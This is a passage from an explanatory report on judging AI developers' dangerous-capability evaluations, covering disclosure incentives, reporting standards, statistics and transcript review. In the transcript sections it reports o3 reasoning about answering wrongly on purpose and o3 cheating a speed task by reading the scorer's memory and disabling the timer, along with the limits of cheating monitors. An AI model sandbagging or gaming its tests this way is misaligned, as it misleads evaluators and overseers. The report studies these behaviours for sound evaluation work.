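A reader can learn something about *m* from whether a developer ever publishes bad news. In the worked case, an honest developer would report a flag for 22% of its models. It would have about an 8% chance of publishing ten reassuring reports in a row, while a developer that buries every flag would be certain to do so. Such a run is therefore about twelve times as likely from the dishonest developer. This assumes that a fifth of models are dangerous and that the models are independent of one another. If dangerous models are very rare, a record with no flags is much less suspicious.

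Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, define a credible institution as one that can deliver both good and bad news. In their example, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. The firm thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and will invest heavily only if it becomes at least 75% sure that the economy is good. There is some chance that the leader can secretly replace the bank's finding with her own. If that chance is one in three, a favourable report makes the firm exactly 75% sure, provided the bank's own study would have revealed the truth. If the chance is any higher, no report can get the firm to invest heavily. A small loss of credibility can therefore have a large effect on a reader making a yes-or-no decision.

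Distrust can even help the reader. When the bank is fully independent, the leader does best by commissioning an imprecise study that leaves the firm no better off than having no study. When she can interfere a third of the time, she has to commission a fully revealing study to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises. AI developers might likewise respond to suspicion by running more revealing tests. Unlike the firm in the example, however, a reader who sees only a verdict does not know what kind of test produced it.

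A reader can believe a developer's bad news even when its good news is nearly worthless as evidence. Lawyers similarly give extra weight to admissions against interest, statements that a person would have little reason to make unless they were true. In the worked case, the test flags 180 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so a developer's report that its model is *above* the threshold raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 82%. That figure is the same whether the developer publishes all of its flags or only a tenth of them, as long as it never invents one.

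Developers may, however, treat a model as dangerous merely as a precaution, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. If a developer treats a quarter of the models that pass its test as dangerous, the chance that a verdict of "dangerous" is correct falls from 82% to about 45%. The precaution may be sensible, but it makes the verdict weaker evidence about the model.

An admission can also serve the developer's interests. A company that calls its model dangerously capable is telling customers and investors that it is powerful. In Arghal and colleagues' model, when users expect every dishonest agent to claim high confidence, an agent that reports low confidence seems honest and is sure to get work in the next round. An agent that expects to fail may also report low confidence so that the user won't give it the task and see it fail. Similarly, a developer that declares a model too dangerous to release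 makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether that is true.

Readers should check whether an admission helps or hurts the developer that makes it. OpenAI said that two of the biology tests GPT-6 Astra had passed might be too easy. This weakened the evidence that the model was dangerous, so the remark was not against OpenAI's interest. Anthropic gained little except a reputation for correcting mistakes when it admitted that it had printed wrong figures for a coding test.

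These arguments all concern statements that a developer could make even if they were false. In models of verifiable disclosure, a sender can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Readers in these models treat missing results as bad news, and the sender ends up revealing everything. But Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that the sender may not reveal everything when the reader has only two choices, such as whether to buy.

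## What does publishing the test method add?

A reader who knows how a developer ran its test can judge whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. Suppose the developer in the worked case always reports honestly, but the reader doesn't know whether its test flags 90% of dangerous models or only half. A reader who considers these equally likely should put the chance of danger after a reassuring report at about 7%. If the published method then shows that the test flags 90%, the estimate falls to 2.6%, and if it shows that the test flags half, the estimate rises to 12%. Real methods never show the flag rate this clearly, but a few details can change a reader's estimate a great deal.

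### Details that change the meaning of a score

The question format affects how many questions a model can get right by guessing. If each question has five options and one correct answer, a model that guesses will average 20%. If one or more options can be correct and the model must pick exactly the right set, there are 31 possible answers and a model that guesses will average about 3%.

The answer format mattered in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a single-answer version for its o3 report, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. From those scores, a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at these problems. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires every correct option and no incorrect ones, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version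 may no longer have been able to distinguish the two models. OpenAI had also used an early variant with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used single-answer questions, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers had no warning that the easier format might hide an improvement. For another test in the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

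Open-ended answers avoid the guessing problem but are harder to grade. Suppose that in the invented case the two scientists agreed that 80 answers were right and 100 were wrong, but disagreed about the other 20. The model scores 40% if every disputed answer counts as wrong and 50%, exactly the danger threshold, if every one counts as right. Readers need to know how often the graders disagreed and how they settled it. It also helps to know whether the graders could tell which answers came from a model. An AI grader may favour answers from its own model family, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the grading model and report how closely its grades match those of human experts.

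The developer may have tested an earlier version of the model, which could be weaker than the one it released. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what eight companies had disclosed, reports that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version. The same entry lists no tests for chemical risk, so readers can't assume that Anthropic's biology results also cover chemistry.

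Safeguards can change a score even more. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. Suppose a model refuses 120 of the 200 invented questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Its score is 24% if refusals count as failures, 60% if the developer leaves them out, and 84% if they count as successes. Using extra training to remove the safeguards before testing avoids this problem, but that training can damage the model's performance. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, which is one reason to test both versions.

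The number of runs matters because one run may be unusually good or bad. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with a made-up example in which a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. The average describes what a typical user would get, while the best run gives some idea of what a persistent or lucky user might get.

A threshold based on human performance is also uncertain. In the invented case, ten scientists averaged 50%. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of all such scientists would run from about 39% to 61%. The model's 44% is inside that range, so the developer can't be sure the model is worse than a typical scientist. The threshold depends on the test conditions too. Scientists who were badly paid or short of time would score below their ability, and the low threshold would make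 the model look more dangerous than it is. If each scientist answered only questions in their own speciality, the threshold would be higher and the model would look safer.

Finally, a reader needs to know what result would have changed the verdict. When a verdict depends on several tests, the developer also has to explain how it combines their results. For instance, it could commit to raising the danger level if the model meets any three of five listed conditions, and give the list to a government institute before testing starts.

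### How to read a score when the elicitation is secret

If a developer doesn't disclose how it elicited a model's abilities, the score is only a rough lower limit on what the model can do. In the invented case, a score of 44% therefore can't support the verdict that the model is below 50%, because that verdict requires an upper limit.

McCaslin and colleagues' made-up model illustrates how much elicitation can change a score. The model scores 47.3% with standard prompting, 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that organises the model's work on a task), and 63.7% when it also gets more computing time and the best of five answers to each question is counted. A developer with a 50% threshold could truthfully report this model as above or below it, depending on the method. Real differences can be just as large. METR got about twice Anthropic's score from the same model.

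The highest score isn't always the most relevant, because picking the best of five answers takes someone who can recognise it, and a novice trying to make a weapon often couldn't. ISED therefore recommends that evaluators specify which kind of user they have in mind, since a malicious user may rephrase a question hundreds of times that a typical user would ask once. Good tools can also obscure differences between models. For example, a weak model with a good search tool might match a stronger one on questions about published research. Meta used tools in some biology tests for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and warned that they might mask differences that would appear in other settings.

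A brief statement such as "we used custom fine-tuning" gives readers very little to judge. They need the prompts, the tools, the limits on computing time, and details of any extra training data. Knowing how much effort the developer made also helps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who refine their set-up to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see whether the score was still rising when the evaluators stopped. If successive prompts gave 30%, 41%, 43% and 44%, further work on the prompts would probably have added little, but if they gave 30%, 37% and 44%, the evaluators may have stopped too early.

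### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist of details like these, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories and is the fullest such checklist for tests of chemical and biological abilities. The table applies STREAM to the developer's published method in the invented case.

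| Category | Criteria | What the invented report includes | Some of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | A danger threshold | The kind of misuse the test is about; a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | 200 short-answer questions, two graders, a written answer key | How often the graders disagreed; whether anyone checked the key |
| Elicitation | 3 | No refusal training, no internet access | The prompts; whether the tested version is the released one |
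| Model performance | 3 | 44%, from one run | A confidence interval; results in other set-ups |
| Baseline | 5 | Ten scientists, averaging 50% | How the developer recruited them; how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | A verdict and a threshold set in advance | Disagreements among staff; how long they had to consider the results |

A report gets one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum requirement, and nothing otherwise. To earn half a point for elicitation techniques, for example, a developer must briefly describe how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and what tools and scaffolding it used. The invented report would get nothing for this criterion because it doesn't mention the prompts. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, since some apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones.

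Under the last category, developers should state how long their staff had to interpret the results before release, because in some past releases they had only hours or days. Developers should also predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. Under this demanding standard, all the criteria are equally necessary. For most readers, though, a missing description of the elicitation matters much more than a missing forecast, so two reports with the same number of points could differ greatly in value.

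Information also has to appear in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for expert scores available only in the paper that introduced the test. This rule saves readers from searching for the details, but it means a low grade doesn't prove that the information is unavailable.

STREAM doesn't grade the tests themselves, which matters in practice for biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers, found that the most common published tests quickly become too easy and that it is uncertain what they show about real biological risk.

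### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three model reports: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports among the most detailed of the time, so the grades are probably higher than a typical report in the industry would get. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies could not have written them with it in mind.

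For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. (Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report.) The researchers sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. The grading required judgement, and they accept that others might reasonably disagree with some of the grades. All three had also helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard.

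They worked with 23 criteria instead of 28, presumably because they merged those that are alternatives to one another. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly for at least one test, and eight of them fully. But these figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and the reporting of any single test was much thinner:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
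| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

The companies often left out information that their competitors included. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could improve its reports by adding what the others included, and sometimes a few facts from the paper that introduced a test.

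Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with humans, so readers could see that it was better than those models but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison gives a much more worrying impression than the original chart, but it is imperfect, because on the virology test the experts had answered the harder multiple-response questions while the model answered the single-answer ones.

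No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into a higher or lower danger level.

The lack of sample questions matters most when a test is private. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. A reader can calculate from the number of questions that a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. But the reader can't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for a plan, or whether a general summary would earn a mark. A model that can recall textbook facts is much less worrying than one that can plan a production process, and the same score could come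 from either. Reed and colleagues argue that readers could have learned a good deal from one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. OpenAI had published questions in this form in 2024.

These grades are now over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The thresholds in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra fit that impression. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and of scheming, but urges it to replace qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones. The index rates companies' overall safety practices, so its judgements can't be compared with the STREAM grades.

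Governments are still working out what to ask for. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) asked people who use evaluation reports and people who run the tests to comment on a further draft.

### Other reporting formats

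*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that adds information about the testers. A card should state who they were, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated and 1.15 for how, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. So even a reader who understood the test would often not have known whether the testers had enough time or had a reason to please the developer.

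*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes short summary cards that list each score beside the test, the scoring rule and the type of prompting. Each card should also come with a procedure for challenging a claim and a named team to respond. The researchers tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't establish the scoring rule or the prompting for any of the listed scores. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, they found a single safety score averaged over six sets of questions, so they couldn't tell how the model had done on any particular risk.

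Somebody has to fill in STREAM, audit cards and EvalCards. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues instead gather published results into a database automatically and flag what is missing, which lets readers compare many more reports, but in much less depth. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outside group had reported results. On average, the outside groups had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, and the developers had recorded none. Some of these settings may have been published in places the database doesn't cover.

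### What disclosure costs developers

Writing a fuller report takes time, often just before a commercial launch. To limit the burden, McCaslin and colleagues tried to ask mainly for facts the testers already have, and they provide a three-page template. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Recruiting experts for a baseline is much more expensive, but a developer can get credit for explaining in detail why it didn't do so. This keeps the standard affordable, but it also means a high grade doesn't guarantee a thorough test.

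Publishing the questions can ruin a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Holding back a few questions may not be enough. ISED points out that developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material, so evaluators would need to keep a large share private. The risk of leaking answers into training is a good reason to withhold a test, but it hardly justifies withholding a single sample question.

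Elicitation methods are harder to publish because they may be commercially valuable or help people get past a model's safeguards. Reed and colleagues suggest this may explain why none of the three companies described its elicitation in full. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party that vouches for them.

### What a published method can't establish

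With a good description of the method, outsiders can criticise a test or build their own version. In the invented case, they could have laboratory scientists write another 200 questions and test the predecessor model on them, if it is on sale. If the model scored 60% instead of the reported 35%, either the new questions would be easier or the developer's elicitation would have been weaker, but outsiders couldn't tell which from the published method alone.

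Outsiders also can't tell from a published method whether the developer followed it. A company can describe the settings it intended to use and still misconfigure the run, as OpenAI did with its health evaluations for GPT-6 Astra. It can also cheat. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars even though regulators had published the test procedure.

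An accurate description can also mislead if the developer ran the test several times and described only one run. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model typically scores 52%, and its scores in different but equally reasonable set-ups have a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of five such scores will average about 48.5%. A developer that publishes only the lowest will usually report a score below the threshold, and its description of the method could still be accurate in every detail. STREAM requires developers to disclose whether they tried major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, but readers have to trust the answer.

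## What do per-task scores and transcripts add?

If a developer publishes a separate result for every question, outsiders can redo its calculations and add ones it left out. Right and wrong marks alone are enough to compare two models properly. Outsiders usually also need a question's text to tell whether it is faulty, and a transcript to find out why a model failed.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

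In the invented example, the new model scored 44% and the old one 35%. Suppose the developer says this difference could be due to chance, so the new model needs no more safeguards than the old one. A reader who has only the averages can check the claim in three steps.

- The variance of a score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions. That gives 0.44 × 0.56 / 200 = 0.00123 for the new model and 0.35 × 0.65 / 200 = 0.00114 for the old one.
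- If the two scores vary independently, the variance of the difference is the sum, 0.00237. Its square root is the standard error, 0.049 or 4.9 percentage points.
- The difference of 9 points is about 1.85 standard errors. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because equally good models would differ by that much less than 5% of the time.

On this calculation the developer is right. But the two scores don't vary independently, because both models answered the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy ones, both scores rise, and this luck largely cancels out in the difference. The per-task results show how much the two models' right answers overlap:

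| | Old model right | Old model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 58 | 30 | 88 |
| New model wrong | 12 | 100 | 112 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The models did equally well on 158 questions, so only the other 42 help show which is better. The new model was right on 30 of those and the old one on 12. If the models were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to be the one that got a given question right, like a coin toss. In 42 fair tosses, heads minus tails averages zero, with a standard deviation of √42, or about 6.5. The actual difference is 18, so *z* = 18/√42, or about 2.8. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 0.8% of the time. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.) The 95% interval for the improvement is about 3 to 15 points, compared with about −0.5 to 18.5 from the averages alone.

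So the new model is better at questions of this kind, and the developer's argument fails. The averages alone couldn't have shown this, because they fit many different tables. *z* would have been 4.2 if the new model's 88 right answers had included all 70 of the old model's, but only 1.4 if the models had no right answers in common. The developer could settle the matter by publishing just the four counts, without revealing any of the questions.

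The test assumes that the questions are independent. In OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, each laboratory procedure has three questions, and a model that misunderstands the procedure may get all three wrong. Suppose the 200 invented questions came in 50 sets of four, and the differences between the models' scores had a correlation of 0.3 within each set. The standard error would grow by 38% and *z* would fall to about 2.0, barely significant. Outsiders can make this correction only if the developer shows which questions belong together.

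The paired comparison doesn't make the new model's own score any more certain, so it can't settle whether the model is below the danger threshold.

### Correcting a published score

Suppose an outsider who has the questions finds that 26 of them have wrong answer keys, and that the developer marked the new model right on only one of these. Excluding those 26 questions raises the model's score to 87 out of 174, which is exactly the 50% danger threshold.

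Real tests often have this many faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examined 34,285 tasks from 168 tests and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, where answers are usually numbers, and 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment. The AI auditor will have made some mistakes, but its results suggest that safety tests need this kind of checking more than most.

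Removing faulty tasks can change a result a great deal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) deals with simulated airline customers. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. The researchers measured the share of tasks that each of 13 agents would complete five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so they were almost automatic failures on this measure. The researchers had looked for faults partly by searching for tasks that nearly every agent failed, which would tend to raise the corrected score. But they checked each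 task by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same faults.

An outsider with results from many models can identify suspicious questions by statistics alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies a method from educational testing that correlates models' success on one question with their scores on all the others. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a good question. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. The paper also examines a test of basic deduction with questions such as which animal Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The models' scores therefore apparently differed partly because they tended to name different animals. A developer that publishes results for only two models gives outsiders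 too little data for the correlation method.

An outsider may also want to change the statistical analysis. METR publishes the raw data and analysis code for its time horizons, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve relating success to task length, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then tried other reasonable ways to do the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public ones. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop was due to a few tasks on which the model did very well.

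An outsider fitted a different statistical model to METR's data. The resulting post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves with very different implications for the future fitted the results about equally well. It also claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success were roughly ten times too long. METR staff replied that the post had misunderstood what their method calculated, and its author conceded the point. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as *long* as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the post had mixed tasks that people had been timed on with tasks whose length was only estimated, which the published file marks separately. The exchange didn't produce an agreed number, but the published data let people argue about particular rows. It also showed that outsiders couldn't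 properly calculate the uncertainty, because METR had published the average human time for each task but not the individual times.

If the release includes the model's answers, outsiders can grade them again. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) reports that an AI judge graded the same 1,540 answers about long conversations twice. It accepted 78.25% when it had only a reference answer for comparison, and 90.91% when it could also consult the conversation. The paper is a developer's account of its own product, so the scores themselves deserve caution, but the answers were the same both times. In the invented case, outsiders could grade the 20 answers on which the two scientists disagreed and work out what the score should be.

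### What only transcripts reveal

A model may be marked wrong because it lacked the ability, refused, or had broken tools, and it may be marked right because it solved the problem or found the answer online. An outsider can often tell which from the transcript.

The largest open collection of this kind comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and shared all the logs. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used AI to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests. In eight cases, an agent had found the official answer to a web-research question, either in a copy of the test's dataset or in a paper. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in the test set-up, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may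 not have caused the failures, but readers could not have detected them from the scores alone. On the airline test, the researchers found that one agent's standard instructions included actual test questions, so they had to discard the runs.

Refusals can be just as hard to see from scores alone. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined 6,390 transcripts. They found a model that had refused about 30% of its tasks by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. An automatic grader would mark such an answer wrong. A model may also consider failing on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

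Models also cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a very fast program. Instead, it wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled the timer. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on its main set of software tasks and in at least 30% of runs on its research-engineering tasks, including every run on one of them. METR thinks cheating may have been more common on the research-engineering tasks because the model could read their scoring code.

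Asking the model not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions. In figures reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when told to use only methods that the designer had probably intended. (With 20 runs each, that is 16 against 19, so the instruction probably didn't make things worse.)

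Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is and can cause a false alarm in a danger test, while refusals and broken tools make a model look less capable and can produce a false "below threshold". An outsider who doubts a reassuring verdict should therefore read the transcripts of failed attempts first. Successful cheating may also be informative, since a model that breaks into the scoring system during a hacking test has shown some hacking ability even though it hasn't solved the set problem. Kirgis and colleagues consider the argument that only the outcome matters, and reply that a test is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not exist.

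### How reliably people can find faults in transcripts

Nobody can read tens of thousands of long transcripts, so researchers have AI models search them first. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) tested one such detector, which looks for copied answers, on 53 transcripts that people had labelled. The detector flagged 31 transcripts, 29 of them correctly, and missed nine other cases of copying.

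The detector would do worse in ordinary use, where copying is less common than in this set, in which 38 of the 53 transcripts involved it. The detector also flagged two of the twelve clean transcripts. With the same error rates, if only one run in 20 involved copying, about four in five of its flags would be false. METR had this problem too, and used its automatic methods only to choose which runs people should review.

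The missed cases are harder to count. METR searched one set of runs for cheating in two ways, using an AI monitor and looking for suspiciously high scores. Both methods found two of the same cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the score search alone found one more. Each method missed at least one of these five cases, and nobody knows how many others both missed.

Missing records limit what auditors can conclude. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for three ways test answers could have reached a model: through its training, through lookups during the test, or through the testing software. They confirmed leaks through the testing software in four set-ups, one of them in the past. They could not rule out any of the 27 possible leaks, partly because they treated missing evidence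 as "unknown" rather than as a sign that no leak had occurred. Outsiders face the same limit when a developer publishes only some of its records.

### Shared formats

In 2023, before most of these studies, Burnell and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, that averages hide where AI systems fail, and asked researchers to publish the result for each test item. But these results are hard to use if every organisation arranges them differently.

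*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for test results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to read the score. An optional second file has one line per question, with the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the mark. For agents, it can include the full transcript. Contributors can't alter a record once the project has accepted it, so corrections remain visible. By May 2026 the project's database had more than 200,000 average scores for 22,235 models. Reuel and colleagues took the test results they analysed from this database.

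The researchers used the second file to compare official results for three models on 14 tests with their own results, question by question. This showed why some scores differed, which the averages alone would not have shown. On one test, the official answers from one family of models were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. On another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe.

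Having a format doesn't ensure that people fill it in completely, and in 98% of the records, the service or software that ran the model is unknown. The separate archive described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* holds more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models, but they come from widely used tests of general ability, whereas developers' tests for dangerous abilities are often private. Kirgis and colleagues complain that developers ask the public to trust their scores without evidence. They want developers to routinely release logs from their own tests with each model, restricting access where necessary.

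### Reanalysis in medicine

Medical researchers have more experience of checking raw results. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals with a full data sharing policy* (Naudet et al., 2018) describes an attempt to obtain the data from 37 drug and treatment trials. *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* had published the trials under rules that required the researchers to share their data. Naudet's team obtained adequate data for 17 trials (46%) and fully reproduced the main results of 14. In two others it found errors that didn't change the conclusions, and the last paper didn't describe its analysis well enough for the team to repeat it.

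In *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data*, Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) collected 37 published reanalyses and found that 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about which patients doctors should treat. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams.

The two figures are compatible because Naudet's team repeated the original analysis, whereas many of the reanalyses in the earlier study used different statistics or defined the outcome differently. Researchers are also more likely to publish a reanalysis when they find something new, so 35% is not the error rate of medical trials. If AI tests are similar, outsiders who repeat a developer's calculations will usually get the same answer, and they will learn more by questioning its choice of methods. A promise to share data also means little unless somebody enforces it.

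The comparison with medical trials has limits. Researchers usually register a trial's plan in advance, doctors and hospitals keep their own patient records, and regulators can inspect those records. An AI developer produces all the test data on its own computers, often without a public plan. But an outsider with access to the model may be able to repeat an AI test in days, while repeating a trial takes years and new patients.

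### False records

All these checks assume that the published records are genuine. A developer that wants a lower score can change some marks from right to wrong, and an outsider who has only the marks will see nothing odd. Publishing the answers makes this harder, because outsiders can grade them. But the developer could still publish transcripts from an older, weaker model under the new model's name, or have a language model write fake ones. Somebody has to run the model or watch the test to detect a careful substitution. Outsiders also can't tell from the records of one run whether the developer ran the test several times and published only the most convenient run.

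Detailed records still make deceit riskier for the developer. It can defend a wrong verdict as a matter of judgement, but not an invented transcript, and an employee could prove the fraud by leaking the original. In the earlier worked case, publishing the records should reduce *m*, the chance that a developer hides a worrying result, but not to zero.

### The cost to later tests

If a developer publishes its test questions and answers, later models may learn them, either accidentally through training text collected from the web or because somebody deliberately trains models on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could use METR's published task descriptions to produce training material aimed at those tasks. Only a few tasks determine the time horizon at any given length, so improving on a handful could noticeably raise a model's result.

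This effect is difficult to measure afterwards. Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 did suspiciously well on a public coding test. They matched 100 of its tasks with similar repairs to the same software from outside the test, and asked the model which file the programmers had changed. It was right on 71% of the test tasks and 61% of the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of −3 to 23 points. The model may have remembered some of the answers, or the test tasks may have been a little easier.

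In a test of dangerous abilities, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous, so a developer has little reason to train on them deliberately. Memorisation still makes high scores hard to interpret, because the developer could dismiss a high score as memorisation and outsiders would struggle to show otherwise.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing test questions helps developers remove them from their training data and helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. To protect the questions and answers, it suggests keeping some questions private, giving the rest only to verified researchers, or publishing after a delay. Scores listed only by question number reveal almost nothing about the questions or answers, so the risk of leaking the test is no reason to withhold those scores.

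### Random samples

A developer can limit the damage by publishing transcripts for a random sample of questions. Suppose it releases 40 of the 200. If ten of the 200 runs have a serious fault, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one. If only two do, the chance is 36%. If none of the 40 transcripts shows a serious fault, an outsider can be 95% confident that at most 12 of the 200 runs, or 6%, have one.

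A sample of failures is more useful for checking a claim that a model is below a threshold. Suppose outsiders see a random 40 of the new model's 112 failures and find that in eight the model had refused or its answer had been cut off. That suggests about 22 such cases among all the failures, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 34. Leaving out those 22 questions would raise the score from 44% to 49%, and if the model could have answered them all correctly, it would have scored 55%. The developer would then need more testing to defend its verdict, although the sample wouldn't prove that the model is above the 50% threshold.

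*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures, to separate real failures from grading errors and broken tasks. The paper acknowledges that, because it examined only failures, it can't show how many runs were wrongly marked as successes.

Somebody other than the developer should choose the sample, and only after the developer has committed to the full set of results. Otherwise the developer could pick clean transcripts or tidy up the chosen ones. A sample can also combine random cases with suspicious ones. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier that looked for cheating in o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and ten others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI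 kept nearly all of the reasoning private. But METR had to trust OpenAI to run the classifier and draw the sample properly.

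## When can outsiders rerun the tests themselves?

An outsider who reruns a test has to match the original in five respects, because a mismatch in any of them can change the score.

| What has to match | In the invented case | What a mismatch could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version the developer tested, with its refusal training removed | A public version may refuse some questions |
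| Tasks | The same 200 questions, in the same words | New questions may be easier or harder |
| Elicitation | The same prompts, with no internet access | A better prompt can raise the score |
| Budget | One attempt per question, with the same limit on how long the model can reason | More time or more attempts can raise the score |
| Grader | The same answer key, applied equally strictly | Lenient marking of the 20 disputed answers could raise 44% to 50% |

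### Rerunning the 200 questions

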